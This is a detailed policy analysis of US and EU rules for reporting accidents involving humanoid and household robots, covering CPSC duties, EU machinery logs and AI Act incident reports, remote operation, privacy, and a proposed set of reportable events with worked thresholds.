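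| Source | What has to happen | What CPSC would probably receive | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | The maker learns of the accident and judges it reportable | The model, the suspected fault, the injury and the number sold | The whole accident, if the maker decides it was a one-off |
| Hospital sample | The parents choose a hospital in the sample | The child's age, the injury, the treatment and a short description | The robot |
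| Public complaint | A parent files one online | The maker, the model and the parent's account | Who was controlling the robot, and why the pan slipped |

The maker's decision is the hardest to predict. CPSC counts an injury that needs medical treatment as serious, so the stitches probably qualify. But the maker has to decide whether one dropped pan suggests a defect or an unreasonable risk. It might find grease on the handle and conclude that a person would have dropped the pan too. After five similar complaints, that explanation would be much harder to defend. If the pan had missed the child, the maker would face the same question about risk, but it might never hear about the incident.

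The duty covers products "distributed in commerce", and a company might argue that this excludes a prototype it has placed in a volunteer's home for testing. That argument would be much harder to make for a robot that a customer rents by the month.

The hospital data come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which samples roughly 100 of the more than 5,000 US hospitals with emergency departments. If injured children were spread evenly among those hospitals, the sample would include about two of every 100. That is enough to estimate injuries from a common product such as a ladder, but a few dozen robot injuries a year could be missing from the sample entirely.

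Even if the child went to a hospital in the sample, the staff would record what the parent told them. A nurse who hears "hit by falling pan" has a complete medical explanation and no reason to ask what was holding the pan. CPSC could seldom find out later. It instructs hospitals in its manual not to send names, birthdates or addresses, and fewer than 1% of cases lead to a follow-up investigation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

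A parent could also file a complaint on SaferProducts.gov, CPSC's public website. Of the three, this would be the most useful to other families, because CPSC can publish the complaint with the product's name after giving the maker a chance to respond. The site also accepts reports of a risk of injury, so the parent could file even if the pan had missed. CPSC sends the complaint to the maker, which could then no longer claim to be unaware of the accident. The maker would be exempt from filing its own report only if it knew that CPSC had been adequately informed, and a parent's account would rarely contain the technical information the agency wants.

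The weakness is that a parent has to know about the website and bother to use it. A parent who wants a refund will call the manufacturer instead.

### The dispute over hospital records

In July 2026, CPSC (2026) announced a redesigned version of its hospital system. The agency had been pressing hospitals for records of emergency visits, including visits unrelated to consumer products, as Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*. The records would include patients' names, birthdates, addresses and diagnoses, and would go to a contractor, KONZA Health.

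KONZA told hospitals in a slide deck that they were "required to participate". In August CPSC said that participation was voluntary, according to Robles's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). The letter from Markey's office also points to a contradiction over how long KONZA would keep the data. A proposed contract set a 30-day limit, but Feldman said in an interview that some contact details would be kept for up to six months. In November another group of lawmakers objected to the planned use of AI on patient records, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky and Blumenthal Lead Call for Trump Administration to Halt Program* (2026).

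Adding hospitals would make CPSC more likely to see the child's injury, and contact details would let an investigator call the parents. But the larger system would still start from the medical record. If nobody had written "robot" in it, CPSC would learn only that a pan hit a child and how to reach the family. Asking hospitals to record whether a machine was moving the object would intrude far less on privacy and help more with this accident.

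### NEO and its remote operators

The best-known robot of this kind is NEO, a humanoid made by 1X. It is 5 feet 5 inches tall, weighs just under 66 pounds and can reportedly lift 154 pounds, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. It costs $20,000 for early access or $499 a month.

Reports differ on whether NEO has reached customers. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X has begun full production in Hayward, California, and plans the first private deliveries by the end of the year. Contrary Research's *1X*, an investor's profile, says consumer deployments have already started. Either way, there are probably few NEOs in homes.

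1X says NEO can open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a remote operator to guide it, according to The Robot Report. But when 1X opened orders, Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reported that operators, whom 1X calls "Experts", would do most tasks at launch, and that a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot saw it do nothing autonomously. 1X later said in a press release that NEO was starting to learn on its own. The company does not appear to have published what share of the work its operators do, so outsiders can't tell how much has changed.

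The technology site Live in the Future reports that an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot while watching live video from inside the home. This is remote driving rather than remote assistance. Early buyers must agree to remote driving and to the collection of training data in their homes, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. 1X says that operators need the owner's approval to connect and see people only as blurred shapes, and that owners can mark rooms the robot must not enter.

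Besides the Figure 03 and the R1, NEO's rivals include Tesla's Optimus, which Live in the Future describes as still confined to the company's factory in Fremont. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* also names UniX AI's Panther as a competitor.

If a remote operator was moving the arm when the pan dropped, a 1X employee saw the accident, and the company would find it very hard to deny knowing about it. If NEO was working alone, 1X might learn of the accident only from a complaint. Reported accidents could therefore fall as the robots become more autonomous, simply because fewer employees are watching.

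The company might also argue that an operator's mistake is not a defect in the product. This is fair if the operator was careless. The argument is weaker if the video lagged, the hand gave the operator no sense of grip, or the blurring made a small child hard to see, because these problems belong to the machine that 1X sold.

### Why homes are harder than roads

Kitchen accidents leave less evidence than serious road crashes. After a crash, the police usually write a report, other drivers have seen what happened, and the damaged car needs a repair shop. A household can clean up a kitchen accident itself, and the only record may be a hospital bill.

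People are also less likely to complain about an injury from a household robot than one from a robotaxi. A stranger hit by a robotaxi has good reason to blame the company, but a parent who bought a robot and left it running near a child may blame themselves, or worry that others will. An elderly man with dementia may not be able to explain a bruise, and the relative who notices it may assume he fell. A visiting cleaner could stay silent to avoid trouble with the family that employs her.

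A household robot's cameras may provide the only good record of an incident, but their recordings can also harm people. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had leaked online, including one of a woman on the toilet. Workers in Venezuela had been sent the images to label objects in them for training, and some had shared them on social media. iRobot said that it had never sold these versions to consumers and that the people who had them at home had agreed to the recording. The images still spread through a chain of contractors those people had probably never heard of.

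Makers argue that a robot can learn to work in homes only by working in them. This argument has some merit, because kitchens vary far more than factory lines. 1X is also unusually open with buyers about its operators. Live in the Future nevertheless says privacy researchers should treat the live feed as a "five-alarm fire". Other critics cited by Particle.news worry about hacking and unclear subscription terms.

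A buyer's consent also doesn't cover everyone in the room. A neighbour's child who comes to play hasn't consented, and neither have the child's parents. Ingold notes that Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers such as face scans, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, but the state wrote that law with apps and kiosks in mind. Federal rules require a parent's consent before a company collects data online from a child under 13, but a robot can't always tell a child's face from an adult's.

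If household robots had to store sensor data as California requires of robotaxis, a kitchen accident could produce a recording of an injured, half-dressed child, so the rule would need to strictly limit who could watch it. Some evidence does not require images. A log of the robot's grip force, arm position and control mode could show when a pan began to slip and whether an operator was moving the hand, but not how close the child was standing.

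## The European Union's machine logs and serious-incident reports

From January 20, 2027, new machines sold in the European Union must keep some of the records an investigator would want after a robot accident. But the manufacturer of a warehouse robot will probably have no general EU duty to report serious accidents until August 2028.

| Law | Duty | Who has it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Build the machine to keep certain logs | Manufacturer | January 20, 2027 |
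| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider, the company that markets the AI system | For machinery, through new rules due by August 2, 2028 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Report serious accidents with consumer products | Manufacturer | December 13, 2024 |
| Product Liability Directive | Hand over evidence when a court orders it | The company being sued | Products sold after December 9, 2026 |

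Suppose that in March 2027 a new humanoid robot carrying a crate through a Dutch warehouse loses its balance and falls on a worker, breaking her leg. She spends two nights in hospital.

### The logs a machine must keep

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) correctly gives January 20, 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Many guides, including Osborne Clarke's, give January 14. According to IBF Solutions, the EU miscalculated the dates when it published the law and corrected them in July 2023.

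The logging rules are in an annex to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). They require two logs:

- a tracing log of "data generated in relation to an intervention" and of the safety-software versions uploaded after the machine was sold, for five years after each upload
- a record of the safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems, for one year after the machine collects the data.

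Only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must keep the second log. Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the annex, after a national authority makes a reasoned request. The machine must also be able to show at any time which safety software it is running.

The regulation does not define "intervention". In its rules on tampering, the word means changes to a machine's hardware or software, while another passage uses "operator intervention" for a person stepping in during operation. Since the five-year period starts with a software upload, the tracing log is probably meant to record changes to the machine. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard, also treats tracing logs as part of protecting machines against corruption. If so, the humanoid would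 not have to record that a remote operator had taken over or that a colleague had pressed the stop button.

The decision log might not explain the fall either. A manufacturer could argue that its robot is not "self-evolving" because its software changes only when the company sends an update. The company could also argue that keeping the robot upright is ordinary movement rather than a safety function, so the log need not cover it. The second argument is weak for a heavy robot working beside people, but the text does not rule it out.

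The fall itself may show that the robot does not comply with the regulation, which requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over. If the manufacturer concludes that the robot does not comply and is dangerous, it must tell the authorities immediately. Like the US duty for consumer products, this duty depends on what the company concludes about its own machine.

Some robots may not need logs, because the EU regulation exempts machinery designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It also exempts household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home humanoid with Wi-Fi might count as one. Osborne Clarke assumes that the regulation covers consumer robots, and a humanoid is very different from a washing machine, but the wording is open to dispute.

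### Serious-incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

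Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it finds a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no more than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The first report can be incomplete.

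The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. It published a draft that September but does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), counts hospitalization and temporary impairment of a body function as serious harm, so the worker's broken leg would qualify on both grounds. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which might exclude injuries caused by a robot working exactly as designed. Engineers said the robot that kicked a boy in Xinjiang was working that way.

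Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The European Commission's draft lists software updates and modified log files among these changes. A company that sends an urgent fix to its whole fleet over the internet overnight could overwrite the software that caused the fall. Once the company has informed the authorities, it can send the fix without waiting for permission.

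### What changed in July 2026

When the Commission wrote the draft, Article 73 was set to apply directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on July 27, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the act's rules, including Article 73, do not apply directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German workplace-safety body KAN, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

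The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2, 2028. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it covers few systems so far because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are not yet in effect.

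The amendment requires the new machinery rules to "reflect" Article 73. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) takes this to include serious-incident reporting. That is the natural reading, although the Commission has to put the requirements in an annex about how manufacturers design and build machines. A rule that a robot must record its movements fits there easily, but a rule that a company must write to an authority within 15 days fits less well because it is about the company's conduct. EUROGIP expects the effect to depend on exactly what the Commission writes.

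The list of articles that the Commission must reflect also leaves out Article 26, which requires a company using a high-risk system to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Without an equivalent duty, the Dutch warehouse might not tell the manufacturer about the fall, and the manufacturer's 15 days would then not begin until it found out some other way.

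A humanoid will count as high-risk only if its AI is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Union's definition of a safety component now excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. A balance controller should therefore count as a safety component if its failure could make a humanoid fall on someone.

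Robots being tested could face a reporting duty earlier than robots on sale. The amendment lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in machinery under the AI Act's existing conditions for such tests, which include a requirement that the provider report serious incidents. A country that set up such a scheme in 2027 could receive a report if a prototype fell on someone, but not if a commercial model did. California had a similar imbalance when its disengagement rule covered test cars but not robotaxis in commercial service.

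### Accidents with consumer products

The General Product Safety Regulation has the clearest reporting duty already in force. Under its Article 20, a manufacturer that knows its product has killed someone or seriously harmed someone's health, even temporarily, must report the accident without undue delay through an online portal to the country where it happened. Importers and retailers that learn of an accident must tell the manufacturer.

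The manufacturer must report a serious accident even if it has not decided that the product is defective, a decision it would often have to make first under the US consumer-product rules. If a home humanoid broke a child's arm in Rotterdam, the manufacturer would have to report the accident even if it thought the robot had worked properly. It could still argue that the robot had not caused the injury or, if the injury were only a small cut, that it was not serious.

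The law covers products that are intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use. A humanoid sold only to warehouses would normally fall outside it. But if the Dutch warehouse had bought a cheap model that families also buy, the manufacturer might have to report the worker's injury as a consumer-product accident.

### Evidence in court

The injured worker may also sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which takes effect through national laws. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

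She may not need the robot's log to win. Osborne Clarke notes that courts will also presume a defect if a product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, and will presume that the defect caused the injury if the damage is typical of such a defect. A humanoid that topples while carrying a crate could meet both conditions. The log might then help the manufacturer more, for example by showing that a forklift hit the robot just before it fell.

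The Machinery Regulation requires the decision log to be kept for only one year, but an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim, counted from when they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the robot fell on March 1, 2027, the manufacturer could delete the log in March 2028, while the worker could sue until at least March 2030. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, and it isn't clear whether deleting a log on schedule would lead to a presumption of defect. A careful manufacturer would keep the log after a serious injury, but a manufacturer whose log suggested it was at fault would have a reason to delete it once the year was up.

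Under the Machinery Regulation, the logs exist exclusively to show an authority that the machine complies, so a manufacturer might also argue that a worker can't use them in a lawsuit. The directive does not exempt the logs from disclosure, and a court may well reject the argument.

### One fall, four laws

The table compares the fall in March 2027 with the same accident involving a new robot in September 2028. It assumes that the Commission meets its deadline and adopts a full reporting duty.

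| Law | March 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | An authority can ask for the logs | An authority can ask for the logs |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No report | Report within 15 days under the new machinery rules, if the AI is high-risk |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Report only if the model counts as a consumer product | Report only if the model counts as a consumer product |
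| Product Liability Directive | The worker can sue and ask for evidence | The worker can sue and ask for evidence |

In March 2027, the manufacturer of an industrial humanoid could decide that the robot complied with the rules and report nothing. The worker's employer would normally have to report her injury under national workplace law, but, as in the United States, that report may include little about the robot. EU countries must also send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls" involving certain categories of machinery, but only every five years. The first data were due in July 2025, and the next are due in July 2030.

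By September 2028, manufacturers could have to file too many reports about the same accident. If the robot model was also sold to families, the manufacturer might have to report the same broken leg as both an AI incident and a consumer accident, with different deadlines and perhaps to different authorities. If a hacker caused the fall, a third report could be required, because manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents affecting products with digital elements since September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The draft guidance on Article 73 acknowledges that reporting duties can overlap but leaves the solution for later.

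If the robot had fallen beside the worker without touching her, neither Article 73 nor the consumer-product rule would have required a report, and the only record might have been in the robot's log.

### What a log can and cannot do

A duty to report an accident ensures that an authority hears about it. If the law requires only a log, a record exists, but the Dutch authority has to learn of the fall from somebody else before it can ask for the data. It also has to ask within a year, because the decision record may be gone after that.

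With a good log, the authority can reconstruct events that nobody saw. The log might show that the robot had received new walking software nine days earlier, that it began to tip 0.8 seconds before it hit the worker, and that no remote operator was steering. The authority could then look for similar falls in other robots with the same software. The software version is the only one of these details that the EU's tracing log would clearly have to contain.

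A log also lets others check a company's report, as the video did with Cruise's. The EU's decision record covers different data from the crash recordings that California requires of robotaxi companies, and manufacturers must keep it for one year rather than three.

The EU's logs are of little use for comparing companies. An authority can request a log to check whether a machine complies with the rules, but the regulation does not provide for collecting logs from every manufacturer to calculate how often their robots fall, and it does not require anyone to publish the logs.

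### A proposed independent monitor

A log produced by the robot may repeat the error that caused the accident. If a faulty tilt sensor wrongly measured the humanoid as upright, the log could show it upright until it hit the floor. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint posted on August 14, proposes a separate component, the Independent Conformance Monitor, to produce evidence of how a robot behaved. The preprint sets out eleven requirements for the monitor, each with a test an outside party can carry out.

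The preprint argues that robots are entering factories faster than standards can keep up. No published safety standard specifically covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright, yet EU law imposes consequences when evidence is missing. The Product Liability Directive supports this argument well. The AI Act supports it less, because the July amendment had already removed machinery from most of the act by the time the preprint appeared.

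The preprint also derives three technical limits. The monitor responds too slowly to be part of the system that stops the robot, so it can document a fall but not prevent one. The second limit concerns calibration. Suppose a tilt sensor always reads 0.5 degrees too high and also has random noise of 2 degrees. Averaging 10,000 independent readings nearly removes the noise:

2 ÷ √10,000 = 0.02 degrees

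Averaging more readings doesn't remove the monitor's constant error of 0.5 degrees, so the monitor can't reliably detect a smaller deviation without better calibration.

The third limit is more worrying for an investigator. A monitor that learns what is normal while the robot is still starting up can set its reference wrongly and disable a check without anyone noticing. For example, if the motors draw unusually high current as the robot stands up, the monitor might treat that level as normal and miss a dangerous surge later, and the record would look as though the robot had passed the check.

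The preprint has not been peer-reviewed and includes no empirical validation, so there is no evidence yet that such a monitor would work on a real fleet. Its abstract mentions no commercial interest, but requiring independent monitors would create a market for their sellers. Robot manufacturers would also have to pay for a component that might provide evidence against them.

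## Which robot events should be reported

Seven existing or planned rules cover self-driving car, workplace or product accidents. They differ most in what triggers a report and who decides whether the trigger has been met.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Exposure data | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports (until April 2026) | A takeover after a failure or for safety | The company | Test miles | Yearly reports |
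| California's 2026 rules | System failures, immobilizations, hard braking, crashes | The company for failures, measurements for braking | Autonomous miles | Apparently nothing yet |
| NHTSA's crash order | A crash with a set outcome, such as an air bag deployment | Mostly the outcome itself | None | Monthly files without confidential passages |
| OSHA's urgent reports | A death, hospital admission, amputation or lost eye | The employer, on whether it was work-related | Employees' hours, not robots' | Data for part of the country |
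| CPSC's 24-hour duty | A possible defect or unreasonable risk | The company | Number sold, not hours used | Usually none |
| EU consumer-product rule | Death or serious harm to health | The manufacturer, on whether the product caused it | None | Reports go to authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (for machinery, due by August 2028) | Death, serious harm and some other outcomes | The provider, on whether the AI caused it | None | Reports go to authorities |

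Under all seven, authorities rely mainly on companies to learn of events and describe them, and none requires a record of the hours robots have worked. NHTSA's outcome criteria and California's braking thresholds leave companies the least discretion.

### How a robot differs from a car

A car does one job, and nearly any contact between it and something else is a mistake. A general-purpose robot might do many jobs that require contact, such as folding shirts, carrying boxes and steadying an old man on the stairs. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the IEEE study group's framework, Prather and Keller (2025) expect later humanoids to touch and hold people, for example to help them out of bed. If a rule made every contact reportable, the dangerous contacts would be hard to find among the routine ones.

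Robots can also fall over. The average humanoid model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. Two-legged models stay upright only by constantly correcting their balance. Braking the joints and cutting the power usually makes a fixed robot arm safe, but may topple a humanoid.

A reporting trigger should describe what happened rather than whether something malfunctioned, because a humanoid might slip on a wet floor and fall with every part working. Engineers normally rate a safety function by how often its parts fail per hour. Prather and Keller argue that this suits balance badly, because balance also depends on what the robot is doing and where.

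Robots also drop things, often in private places with no witnesses. Robotaxis occasionally need remote help, but some household robots are sold with remote operation as part of the service.

### What others have proposed

Ingold lists types of events that should be reported, from injuries to cybersecurity incidents, but sets no thresholds for them. He would also sort robots by risk, with humanoids that care for children, patients or the elderly in the highest group and other home robots with arms in the next.

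Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots* suggests that cities use contracts and permits to require companies to report incidents and disclose how many remote operators they employ. It also points to ISO 4448, a draft series of standards for sidewalk robots that covers incident reporting. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people in Chicago had signed a petition against delivery robots, and over a quarter of them had described incidents, including robots that blocked wheelchairs and strollers. A reporting rule limited to injuries would miss many of these incidents.

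The essay expresses less concern about robots in private interiors, comparing them to automated heating systems, which came under existing laws with little trouble. The comparison is weak because a robot, unlike a heating system, might carry a hot pan past a child.

Robot makers prefer voluntary measures. Agility Robotics' *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future* calls for voluntary standards "rather than prescriptive regulation", and none of its six policy proposals would require companies to report incidents. The company's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, argues that industry-led frameworks would let innovation continue while keeping the public's trust, according to The Robot Report's *Agility outlines six recommendations for U.S. humanoid robot policies* (2026). The argument is reasonable for robots that work apart from people. According to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for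 humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*, Johnson has said that all humanoids currently have to work in a cell that keeps people away, although those that dance at festivals clearly do not. She also says the real market is outside the cell, where the argument for voluntary measures is much weaker.

Some of what Agility wants would require incident data anyway. It asks the government to reward employers who reduce safety incidents by using robots, which would be hard to do fairly without counting the incidents robots cause. Its co-founder told senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). Agility says in its policy paper that its robots have moved over 100,000 totes, but it doesn't give the number dropped.

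Consumer groups do not appear to have published a list of reportable events for home robots. But the IEEE study group interviewed 12 non-engineers, who wanted protection from emotional distress and misuse of their data as well as from physical harm. A leaked video needs different investigators and evidence from a fall, so it probably belongs under privacy law rather than in the same report.

On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on a mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoids, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The standard would make responsibility traceable and give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter. The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an earlier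 draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, which also included unique identifiers. A fixed code would help an authority connect several accidents to one machine, but neither article mentions a duty to report accidents.

The list below, ordered from the most serious events to the least, is a proposal that no authority has adopted. It borrows from the rules for cars, workplaces and products. Its numbers are starting points and should be corrected using accident data.

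### Injuries

A company should report any event in which a robot, or something the robot carried or moved, leaves a person dead, unconscious or in need of more than first aid. The event counts whether the robot hit, trapped or burned the person, or the person fell while getting out of its way.

This is wider than NHTSA's hospital trigger and does not depend on a defect. It would cover a child who needs three stitches after a robot drops a pan. The drawback is that some reports would be about accidents the robot hardly caused, such as a worker tripping over one that was parked and switched off. An authority can set those aside quickly, but if companies did the filtering, nobody outside would know what they had removed.

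A company that wants to report fewer injuries would most likely treat them in its own clinic, where a cut that needs stitches can be recorded as "first aid". The rule should therefore list injuries that must be reported no matter who treats them: broken bones, wounds that need closing, burns that blister and any loss of consciousness.

### Forceful or unintended contact

Industrial robot standards already limit how hard a robot may touch someone. Under ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, a robot can keep its distance and slow down or stop as a person approaches, or it can limit its force so that any contact stays below the onset of pain.

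Prather and Keller warn against applying these force limits to humanoids. The specification covers arms on a fixed or stable base and people deliberately working with them, not chance collisions with bystanders. It is also unknown how the force of a humanoid's whole moving body would spread over a person. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has the same limitation.

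The limits can still be useful for reporting. Somebody may get hurt if a designer wrongly relies on a limit, but an error in a reporting rule that uses the same limit usually leads only to an unnecessary report or a missed one. A contact above the limit should be reportable, as long as nobody treats a contact below it as proof of safety. Research may produce better limits. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on standards.

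Force alone is not enough, because many robots can't measure it everywhere. The Figure 03 has tactile sensors that detect a force of three grams, but a robot that kicks someone would need to measure the blow at its foot. Contact should therefore be reportable if any of these is true:

- the measured or estimated force is above the ISO limit for that part of the body, or above the lowest limit if the robot can't tell which part it touched
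- the person did not ask for the contact, the task did not need it, and the part of the robot that touched them was moving at more than 0.5 metres per second
- the contact knocks the person over or traps them.

The second condition would cover the kick in Xinjiang but not a robot's elbow slowly brushing a sleeve. Applying this condition requires a record of what the person asked for. China's planned ethics standard could help, because it would require a user to confirm intimate physical contact before the robot begins.

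A company could report fewer events by fitting fewer or less sensitive sensors, much as a carmaker with poor telemetry reports fewer crashes. To remove that advantage, the rule could treat a missing measurement as one above the limit. A company with no force data would then have to report a contact if a customer complained that the robot had struck her.

### Falls, dropped loads, fire and damage

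A falling humanoid carries a lot of energy. If the average model's centre of mass is about 0.8 metres above the floor, a fall releases:

66 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 517 joules

That is about ten times the energy of a 5-kilogram box dropped from one metre. The danger depends on who is within reach. Prather and Keller describe, as an illustration, a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction the robot is moving. For a standing robot of average height, the zone covers:

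π × 1.63² ≈ 8.3 square metres

A fall with someone inside that zone should be reported individually, even if the robot misses them. Other falls hurt no one, but they should still be counted in a regular total because they can reveal a faulty software update well before it causes an injury.

The rules also have to distinguish a fall from a deliberate crouch. The maker could declare in advance which poses the robot uses to protect people, and any other descent to the ground would count as a fall. A company might then declare lying face down a protective pose to avoid reporting falls. Accepting only poses that the robot reaches under control and can hold with the power off would prevent most of this, and a laboratory can test both conditions.

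For dropped loads, the energy of the object is a reasonable threshold. A drop should be reportable if someone is inside the fall zone and the object lands with more than 10 joules. A 1.2-kilogram pan falling from a 0.9-metre counter just qualifies:

1.2 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 10.6 joules

Dropping anything sharp, hot or made of glass should be reportable, whatever the object weighs. A company might record a drop as a deliberate release, so the rule should define a drop as any object leaving the robot's hand before something else supports it. Weight should be easier to determine, since a humanoid has to estimate its load to keep its balance.

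Any fire, battery smoke or leak should be reportable regardless of cost. NHTSA's $1,000 threshold for other damage suits cars, which are expensive to repair, but a household robot could break a television every month without ever reaching it. A limit of $250 would suit homes better. In a warehouse, the value of the goods being carried should not count, because a dropped box of phones is no more dangerous than a dropped box of towels. Companies could keep the reported damage below the limit by claiming that the broken item was old and worth little, so damage should be valued at the price of a new replacement.

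### Failure to stop

If someone presses the stop button or gives the stop command described in the manual, the robot should be still and stable within the time its maker has stated. A company should report every time a robot fails to do this, even in an empty room. The stop button or command is often the last protection a person has, and failures should be rare enough that reporting each one takes little work.

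A balancing robot, such as a humanoid, may need another step to avoid falling when it is told to stop in mid-stride, so its stopping time should be measured until it reaches a stable pose, not until its motors switch off. Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second and its maker states a stopping time of 0.8 seconds. If it keeps walking at that speed for 1.5 seconds after the stop command, it travels 0.7 metres further than a person in front of it would expect from the stated time.

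The obvious trick is to state a very long stopping time. ISO 13855, a standard for calculating safe distances around machines, offers a counter-measure, because the distance depends partly on how long the machine takes to become safe. If a robot and a person approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, the simplest version of the calculation gives:

0.8 seconds × 2 m/s = 1.6 metres

3 seconds × 2 m/s = 6 metres

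If the maker had to use the same stopping time for both purposes and exaggerated it, its customers would have to keep people 6 metres away.

ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, may eventually settle some of these definitions. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation and appears not to have published the final version by early December 2026. The draft excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator, but a reporting rule should cover both.

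### Interventions

Most interventions prevent nothing worse than a delay. The ones that matter most are those that stop a robot from hurting someone, but California's disengagement reports showed what happens when a company decides afterward what safety required. A measured test would leave less room for that. An intervention should be reported individually if the robot or its load was less than two seconds from a contact that the task did not call for:

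time to contact = distance ÷ closing speed

For example, a parent presses stop when a robot's hand is 0.6 metres from a toddler's face and approaching at 0.5 metres per second. The hand would have reached the child in 1.2 seconds, so the company has to report the stop. The company should also report an intervention that catches a falling robot or its load.

The test misses the cases an investigator would most want to see, those in which the robot never detected the toddler and so logged no distance. The person who stepped in should be able to mark the event as dangerous, which would make it reportable whatever the log contained. The company could add its own account, or a simulation suggesting that no harm would have occurred without the intervention, but could not remove the event.

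All other interventions would appear only in totals, sorted into five classes.

| Class | How to recognise it | If it did not prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone uses the stop button or command | Count it |
| Physical correction | Someone on site moves the robot or its load by hand | Count it |
| Remote driving | A remote operator directly sets the robot's movements | Count takeovers and minutes |
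| Remote assistance | A remote person gives information or a goal | Count requests and long waits |
| Planned help | The session was scheduled before the task began | Count minutes |

Emergency stops are the easiest events to count because the robot records them. People press the button when they are worried, but they also often press it during training, at the end of a shift or by accident. A worker who knew that every press would be reported to the authorities might hesitate to press it, a concern that critics raised about California's test drivers. Counting all stops but reporting only the dangerous ones individually reduces the pressure not to stop the robot, although it doesn't remove it.

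Physical corrections are harder to count. If a worker straightens every hundredth part that a robot puts down, a count would show how much the robot depends on her. But the robot may not detect the corrections, and asking her to write down each one would be tedious and unreliable. A more realistic rule would count only corrections in which she moves the robot or something it is holding, since its joints can register the push. Her employer is better placed than the robot's maker to record the rest. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, a 2026 part of the standard for industrial mobile robots covers the responsibilities of companies that use them, and a requirement to keep such records might fit there.

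The best reason to report remote driving is that it changes who was responsible for a movement, as in Tesla's two remote-driving crashes in Austin. Buyers can also learn from a high share of remote driving that the robot does less by itself than its advertising may suggest. But a customer who schedules an operator to do the ironing has bought that service, and a separate report on each session would be useless. Companies will object that the totals are commercially sensitive and lead to unfair comparisons. The comparisons would be unfair if one company's operators iron and another's only open doors, which is a reason to publish the type of task along with the minutes.

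The case for individual reports is weakest for remote assistance. A robot that requests help before lifting a full pot is probably safer than one that guesses, and a rule that penalised requests would push companies toward guessing. Long waits for help can cause problems, however, as the San Francisco power cut showed. If a robot blocks someone's way or holds a load for more than two minutes because nobody has answered its request, the company should count that separately. A frozen 66-kilogram robot in a hallway can stop an old woman from getting past, even if it never touches her.

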